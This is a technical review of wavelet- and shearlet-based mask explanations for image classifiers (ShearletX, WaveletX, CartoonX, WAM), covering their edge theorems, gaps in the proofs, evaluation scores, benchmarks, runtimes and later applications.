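For ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues define edges through the wavefront set, a concept from the theory of differential equations that records where an image is not smooth and in which direction. Take an image $g$, a point $p$ and a direction $\theta$. Multiply $g$ by a smooth bump $\phi$ that equals 1 at $p$ and vanishes outside a small neighbourhood. The pair $(p, \theta)$ is $k$-regular if, for some such bump and some constant $C_k$, the Fourier transform of the product satisfies

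$$\big|\widehat{\phi g}(\xi)\big| \le C_k\,(1+|\xi|)^{-k}$$

for all frequencies $\xi$ that point in nearly the direction $\theta$. The wavefront set $\mathrm{WF}(g)$ contains every pair that fails this condition for at least one $k$. If an image consists of smooth areas with jumps along smooth curves, these pairs are the points on its edges, each with the direction that runs straight across the edge.

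Kutyniok and Labate proved that, for one specific kind of shearlet, the decay of the shearlet coefficients exactly determines the wavefront set. Grohs (2009) extended this result to a much larger class of shearlets in *Continuous Shearlet Frames and Resolution of the Wavefront Set*. A pair of a position and a direction lies outside the wavefront set if and only if the coefficients at nearby positions and directions shrink faster than every power of the scale $a$.

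The ShearletX theorem states that if $\hat x$ is the image $x$ after masking its shearlet coefficients with a bounded mask, then

$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat x) \subset \mathrm{WF}(x).$$

The proof uses both directions of Grohs's theorem. If a pair lies outside $\mathrm{WF}(x)$, the coefficients of $x$ near that pair shrink faster than every power of $a$. The masked coefficients are no larger, so they do too, which implies that the pair also lies outside $\mathrm{WF}(\hat x)$.

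Wavelets have only three orientations, so the WaveletX theorem uses a measure of smoothness without direction. An image $g$ is Lipschitz $\alpha$ in a region if there is a constant $K$ such that, for every point $w$ in the region, some polynomial $q_w$ of degree at most $\alpha$ satisfies

$$|g(u) - q_w(u)| \le K\,|u-w|^{\alpha}$$

for all $u$ in the region. A point is regular if the image is Lipschitz $\alpha$ around it for some $\alpha \ge 1$. At a jump, only $\alpha = 0$ works. The theorem states that masking the wavelet coefficients leaves every regular point regular.

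This proof also uses the decay of wavelet coefficients. Around a point where the image is Lipschitz $\alpha$, the coefficient of a wavelet of width $a$ is at most a constant times $a^{\alpha+1}$. Each time the width halves, this bound falls by at least a factor of four at a regular point, but only by a factor of two at a jump. Multiplying the coefficients by a bounded mask changes the constant but not the exponent.

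### Testing the argument

The pixel row (8, 2, 2, 2) shows that the WaveletX theorem needs a condition that its printed version leaves out. If a mask removes the fine Haar coefficients, each pair of pixels is replaced by its average, and the row becomes (5, 5, 2, 2). The new row has an edge between the second and third pixels, where the original was flat.

The same thing happens in a continuous image that is 8 in its left quarter and 2 everywhere else. Removing one scale of Haar coefficients moves the edge to the middle. Yet the printed theorem covers Haar wavelets, because it requires only an orthonormal basis of wavelets that vanish outside a bounded region. The proof controls the fine wavelets near a point and then assumes that adding back the coarse ones adds no edges. This is true for sufficiently smooth wavelets, but a coarse Haar wavelet has a jump in the middle.

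With Haar wavelets, a mask can create edges even in an image of a blank wall. After five rounds, the transform of a 256 × 256 image still contains 64 block sums, each with its own mask entry. Alternating these entries between 1 and 0 produces a chessboard of 32 × 32 pixel squares. This may be why CartoonX produced large square blocks with Haar wavelets. Smoother wavelets would produce soft patches instead.

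The ShearletX proof has a different gap. It treats the masked coefficients of $x$ as the shearlet coefficients of $\hat x$ on the grounds that the transform is invertible. The two lists would be identical for an orthonormal basis, but they generally differ for a redundant system such as shearlets.

To see why, suppose a transform stores the number 6 twice, as (6, 6), and its inverse takes the average. The mask (1, 0) leaves (6, 0), and the inverse returns 3. But the transform of 3 is (3, 3), so the coefficient that the mask set to zero is now 3, half its original value. Masked shearlet coefficients can reappear in the same way because shearlets overlap. A complete proof has to show that large coefficients on an edge don't spread to places or directions where the coefficients shrank quickly before masking.

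Kutyniok and Labate prove two results that help with this. The overlap between two shearlets falls off rapidly as their scales, directions or positions move apart. And if a list of coefficients shrinks fast enough over a bounded set of places and directions, the picture built from it has a rapidly decaying Fourier transform. The list doesn't have to be the transform of any image, so it can be masked. The corresponding half of Grohs's proof also uses only the sizes of the coefficients. The theorem is probably true for continuous images and suitable shearlets, but neither paper discusses masks, so someone would still have to write out the argument.

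A larger limitation is that both theorems concern ever finer scales, while a digital image has no detail smaller than a pixel. The theorems hold for any bounded mask, including one that makes a few coefficients a thousand times larger and leaves the rest unchanged. With smooth wavelets, such a mask could turn a faint shadow into strong ripples without contradicting the theorems, because a ripple looks smooth if we zoom in far enough. On a pixel grid, a steep ripple can look the same as an edge. Kolek and colleagues reply that digital images approximate continuous ones better as the resolution increases, and they test the prediction by counting false edges. At a fixed resolution, that count is stronger evidence than the theorems.

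Grohs proves that multiplying an image by a smooth function doesn't enlarge its wavefront set, so a sufficiently smooth pixel mask, like ShearletX, creates no new edges. The advantage of ShearletX is that its mask doesn't need to be smooth.

Finally, a mask can still create a misleading object from real edges. Grass, fur and patterned fabric contain edges in almost every direction, so a mask that keeps only some of them can leave a shape that nobody would see in the photograph. The cat that CartoonX produced from a dog's head and a leopard-print chair may be an example. If all its outlines come from the dog and the chair, it contains no false edges, and neither theorem rules it out.

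## How ShearletX was measured against other methods

Kolek and colleagues compared ShearletX with three other mask methods, using two scores they designed. The hallucination score counts false edges, to test whether what their theorems predict for idealized images also holds for real photographs. The conciseness-preciseness (CP) score compares how much of the class probability an explanation keeps with how much of the image it keeps. They wanted new scores because the usual tests of saliency maps need a ranking of all the pixels by relevance, whereas a mask whose entries are mostly close to 0 or 1 only separates what it keeps from what it removes.

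### The hallucination score

An edge detector marks the edge pixels in the photograph and in the explanation. The score is the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation, divided by the number in the photograph:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\mathrm{Edges}(\text{explanation}) \setminus \mathrm{Edges}(\text{image})\big)}{\#\,\mathrm{Edges}(\text{image})}.$$

If a photograph had 1,000 edge pixels and its explanation had 10 edge pixels that the photograph lacked, the score would be 0.01. Kolek and colleagues saw very few false edges in pictures with scores near this level.

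The same false outline scores lower in a photograph with more edges. An outline of 100 pixels scores 0.1 in a photograph with 1,000 edge pixels but 0.01 in one with 10,000. The formula also counts a real edge as false if the explanation shifts it by one pixel. An explanation that shows a misleading object made entirely of real edges scores 0.

The edge detector is based on shearlets, which ShearletX also uses to build its explanations. The authors chose it because it found edges more reliably than the standard Canny detector and has a sound mathematical basis. But the shared use of shearlets could favour ShearletX, or it could make the detector especially sensitive to the false edges that ShearletX produces. Repeating the count with a different detector would show whether either effect occurred.

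Kutyniok later worked on a more general measure, presented in *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025), which uses wavelets and shearlets to locate hallucinations in reconstructed images. *CHEM* describes the ShearletX score as tailored to image classifiers.

### The CP score

The CP score is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}}.$$

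The score's numerator is the class probability for the masked image divided by the probability for the original. Computing it requires running the classifier on the final masked image, a check that the CartoonX algorithm lacks. The denominator is the information in the masked image divided by the information in the original. A hypothetical explanation that keeps 90% of the probability and 10% of the information would score 9, while the original image scores 1.

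Kolek and colleagues measured information in three ways:

- CP-$\ell_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coefficients in each method's own representation. These are shearlet coefficients for ShearletX, wavelet coefficients for WaveletX and pixel values for pixel masks.
- CP-$\ell_1$ Pixel adds up the absolute pixel values, whatever the method.
- CP-Entropy estimates how many coefficients share the energy (the sum of squares) in the method's own representation. If $p_i$ is the share of coefficient $i$, the estimate is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, which equals $k$ when $k$ coefficients have equal shares.

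Two of the versions use each method's own representation because shearlets and wavelets describe images more sparsely than pixels do. Comparing the explanation with the full image in the same representation is meant to cancel this advantage.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. The row (8, 8, 2, 2) from the Haar example has coefficients 10 and 6. If a mask removes the 6, the row becomes (5, 5, 5, 5). The retained information is then 10/16, or about 63%, under CP-$\ell_1$ and about 56% under CP-Entropy. Under CP-$\ell_1$ Pixel it is 100%, even though the edge is gone, because both rows add up to 20.

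The retained information used in CP-Entropy can increase even when a mask removes part of an image. For example, suppose an image has two coefficients, 10 and 6. If the mask lowers the 10 to 6, both coefficients have equal energy, and the retained information is 112%.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio can be high even when an explanation doesn't preserve the classifier's decision. An explanation that keeps 20% of the probability with 1% of the information scores 20, while one that keeps 90% with 10% scores only 9, yet the classifier may no longer give the first picture the same label. Very small denominators can also dominate an average. For example, nine images with a score of 5 and one with a score of 100 have a mean of 14.5. A fairer comparison would require every method to keep, say, 90% of the probability and then measure how much of the image each one needs.

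### Four mask methods on 500 images

For the main experiment, Kolek and colleagues explained the decisions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on 500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They compared ShearletX, WaveletX, the smooth pixel mask with its area fixed at 20% of the image, and a pixel mask with no smoothness rule.

The unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores, while the smooth pixel masks had almost no false edges. ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately more false edges than the smooth masks, but their worst scores were far lower than those of the unconstrained masks. ShearletX did slightly better than WaveletX.

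These results are good evidence that masking shearlet or wavelet coefficients prevents most false edges without a smoothness constraint. Unconstrained pixel masks produce so many more false edges that a different edge detector would probably not close the gap. The small difference between ShearletX and WaveletX is less certain to hold under a different detector. The smooth pixel mask still produces the fewest false edges, so the case for ShearletX depends on whether its other advantages outweigh having a few more.

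The CP scores are meant to measure that gain. ShearletX beat the smooth pixel masks and WaveletX on all three versions of the score. The unconstrained pixel masks had the highest CP-Entropy, probably because a few bright strokes concentrate the energy in few pixels. The authors disqualify these masks for their false edges, which is reasonable but shows that a high CP score alone doesn't make an explanation good.

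The comparison with smooth pixel masks inherently favors ShearletX, which can keep as little as each image allows, whereas the smooth mask method maximizes the class score within a fixed area. If that area is 20% of the image and has average brightness, the mask retains about 20% of the pixel values, so its CP-$\ell_1$ score is only about 5 even if it keeps the full class probability. The test was therefore repeated with areas of 10% and 5%, which raise this figure to about 10 and 20. ShearletX kept its lead with both ResNet18 and MobileNetV3-Small.

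ShearletX also optimizes something close to what the scores measure. Its objective rewards a high class probability and penalizes the total brightness of the explanation, which is the denominator of CP-$\ell_1$ Pixel. That version of the score is the most comparable across methods, because it alone has the same unit for all of them, but it also most resembles the ShearletX objective. The penalty can't be the only reason ShearletX scored well, since WaveletX has the same penalty with a larger weight and still scored lower.

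### Insertion and deletion tests

Kolek and colleagues also compared ShearletX with the pixel attribution methods Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop. They used 50 random ImageNet images and three classifiers (MobileNetV3-Small, ResNet18 and VGG16). The insertion and deletion tests work like the ones for CartoonX, but they record the class probability instead of the distortion. Insertion adds components and deletion removes them, both starting with the most relevant.

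One version of the tests inserted or deleted shearlet coefficients for ShearletX and pixels for the other methods, with zeros in place of whatever was missing. In the insertion test, the probability rose fastest with ShearletX at first, but collapsed after its peak. The mask had set the remaining coefficients to about zero without ranking them, so the test added them in arbitrary order. In the deletion test, the probability fell quickly at first and then more slowly for the same reason.

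ShearletX's fast start is hard to interpret because, as in the CartoonX test, the same percentage of components can represent different amounts of the image for different methods. There are 49 shearlet coefficients for every pixel value, so 1% of them is about half as many numbers as the whole image contains, although they overlap heavily. At that point, the other methods have inserted 1% of the pixels.

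The other version avoids this problem by ranking pixels for every method. For ShearletX, the authors ranked pixels by their magnitude in the explanation and replaced them with blurred values. They also lowered both penalties to 0.5, since pixels that the mask removes completely can't be ranked. To their surprise, ShearletX beat the other methods on insertion for two of the three classifiers. On deletion it was competitive but not the best.

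This result is stronger evidence, although 50 images is a small sample. It is also odd, because Kolek and colleagues insisted in their CartoonX work that such a picture is not a heatmap. Ranking by magnitude puts a black dog last even if the classifier relied on it, which may be one reason the deletion results were weaker.

### Runtime

The improvement in detail makes the method slower. Kolek and colleagues measured these times for explaining one decision of MobileNetV3-Small:

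| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 |
| LIME | 5.22 |
| WaveletX | 7.99 |
| Smooth pixel mask | 11.61 |
| ShearletX | 54.26 |

ShearletX takes about 4.7 times as long as the smooth pixel mask and 6.8 times as long as WaveletX. Explaining 500 images would take seven and a half hours with ShearletX, compared with under three minutes with Integrated Gradients.

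ShearletX and WaveletX both use 300 optimization steps with 16 noise samples per step, so both run the classifier 4,800 times. The extra 46 seconds must come mostly from the shearlet transform and the larger mask, so a faster classifier would save little time. The authors suggest using a less redundant shearlet system, which would shrink the mask, and training a neural network to predict a good starting mask. Dubbeldam and colleagues gained nothing from simple heuristics for choosing the starting mask in CartoonX, but a trained network might do better.

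### A harp, a throne, a crab and an iron

The paper also compares the methods' explanations visually. VGG correctly labelled a photograph of a child playing a harp, and only ShearletX separated the harp from the child. The authors take this to mean that the network can recognize a harp without a person playing it. In a photograph of a throne, ShearletX removed the surrounding decorations. Guided Backprop also highlighted the floor tiles, while Grad-CAM and the smooth pixel mask marked only a rough area.

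In the other two examples, MobileNetV3-Small mislabelled some hangers as "crab" and a soccer ball as "iron". The authors write that only ShearletX reveals the crab and the iron that the classifier detected.

The conclusion about the harp is easier to test than those about the crab and the iron. If the classifier still gives "harp" a high probability when it receives the masked picture, the child isn't needed for that label. The conclusions about the crab and the iron depend on what a viewer recognizes, and the viewer already knows the label, as with the CartoonX examples. A study could have shown people the pictures without labels and asked them to guess the classifier's answer. Neither the CartoonX paper nor the ShearletX paper reports a study with human users, although both methods are supposed to make explanations easier to interpret.

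### Gradients on wavelet coefficients

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, kept the idea of explaining decisions with wavelets but dropped the optimized mask. Their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) computes how sensitive the class score $f_c$ is to each wavelet coefficient. If $z$ lists the coefficients of the image $x$ and $W^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, then

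$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial W^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}.$$

WAM computes the gradient with respect to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. One variant averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. The other integrates it along a path from zero to the image's coefficients, as Integrated Gradients does. Both variants score every coefficient, so WAM provides the full ranking that ShearletX lacks. WAM also works on sound and three-dimensional scans.

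Adding up the scores at each scale shows how much a classifier relies on fine detail. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Kasmi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than versions trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier). CartoonX and ShearletX show what image content is enough for a single decision, but neither scores each scale.

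On 1,000 ImageNet images classified by an EfficientNet, the insertion and deletion scores, averaged over the whole test, were as follows:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| WAM, SmoothGrad variant | 0.447 | 0.097 |
| WAM, Integrated Gradients variant | 0.419 | 0.049 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 |

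The best insertion score, 0.447, and the best deletion score, 0.049, belong to different variants. The paper's main table lists both scores in one row, but its appendix lists them separately, as shown here. Only the appendix version is consistent with the paper's measure of faithfulness, which is insertion minus deletion.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. For WAM, the inserted features are wavelet coefficients, so if the other methods insert pixels, the comparison has the same problem as the CartoonX test. Kasmi and colleagues also report that three kinds of wavelet gave image scores identical to eight decimal places, which is surprising because a partly rebuilt image should look different with each wavelet. WAM had no advantage on another measure, the correlation between the importance of a set of features and the drop in probability when they are removed. Its variants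 averaged 0.213 and 0.171 over four networks, compared with 0.228 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

The WAM paper's numerical tests don't include CartoonX or ShearletX. The authors chose to compare WAM with gradient-based methods, which they consider more reliable and efficient than methods that perturb the input. In an appendix, they optimized their own mask over wavelet coefficients, setting the removed ones to zero instead of adding noise. They could remove up to 90% of the coefficients while keeping the class score about as high, and they say the resulting images qualitatively reproduce the results of Kolek and colleagues. This supports the idea that a small set of wavelet coefficients can be enough for a decision, but it doesn't show which method explains decisions better.

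The pictures also showed that the network relied heavily on texture. As the penalty increased, the background disappeared first, then the colours and finally the object's shape. An explanation made of smooth areas and clean outlines could leave out what such a network uses most.

### Newer alternatives

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) continue the work on pixel masks in *What Pixels Are Enough?* They search for a small set of pixels that keeps a network's output close to the original. They fill the rest with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same image, and randomly crop, rotate and recolour the result during optimization. Their objective has no smoothness term, so the hallucination score would be a useful test of whether the fill and random changes also prevent false edges. Their review of earlier methods covers the masks of Fong and Vedaldi but mentions neither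 CartoonX nor ShearletX.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) addresses speed and the need for gradients with a wavelet-based method that needs only a model's outputs. The method starts with large regions and examines smaller ones only where the prediction changes. On gigapixel microscope slides, it needed a median of 176 model runs, while ShearletX uses 4,800 for one ordinary photograph.

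### How others have used CartoonX

Khare, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images*, applied CartoonX to a network that classifies images of the cervix as high or low risk. They also tried Grad-CAM, LIME and Pixel RDE, but preferred CartoonX because its explanations lay around the cervix, while Pixel RDE sometimes marked areas far from it. They based this on example images and did not score the explanations.

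An explanation can highlight a medically sensible area without being faithful to the classifier. The 3,153 images came from only 178 women, and Khare and colleagues describe randomly splitting the images into training and test sets. If images of the same woman ended up in both sets, the network could have learned to rely on incidental features such as lighting. The marks that looked medically wrong might then have accurately shown what the network used.

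Zhang and Huang (2025), in *RW-Net*, used CartoonX to train a classifier rather than to explain one. Their network recognizes three-dimensional objects from very few examples. It turns each object into six flat images, and CartoonX masks remove the parts of those images that an earlier copy of the network didn't need. On scanned real objects, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy was 62.55% with the weakest sparsity penalty and 59.74% with the strongest.

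CartoonX seems to account for only about half of the small overall gain. The base network reached 61.97%, and adding a wavelet-based layer without CartoonX raised this to 62.23%. The remaining gain with CartoonX was about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the reported uncertainty of about half a point.
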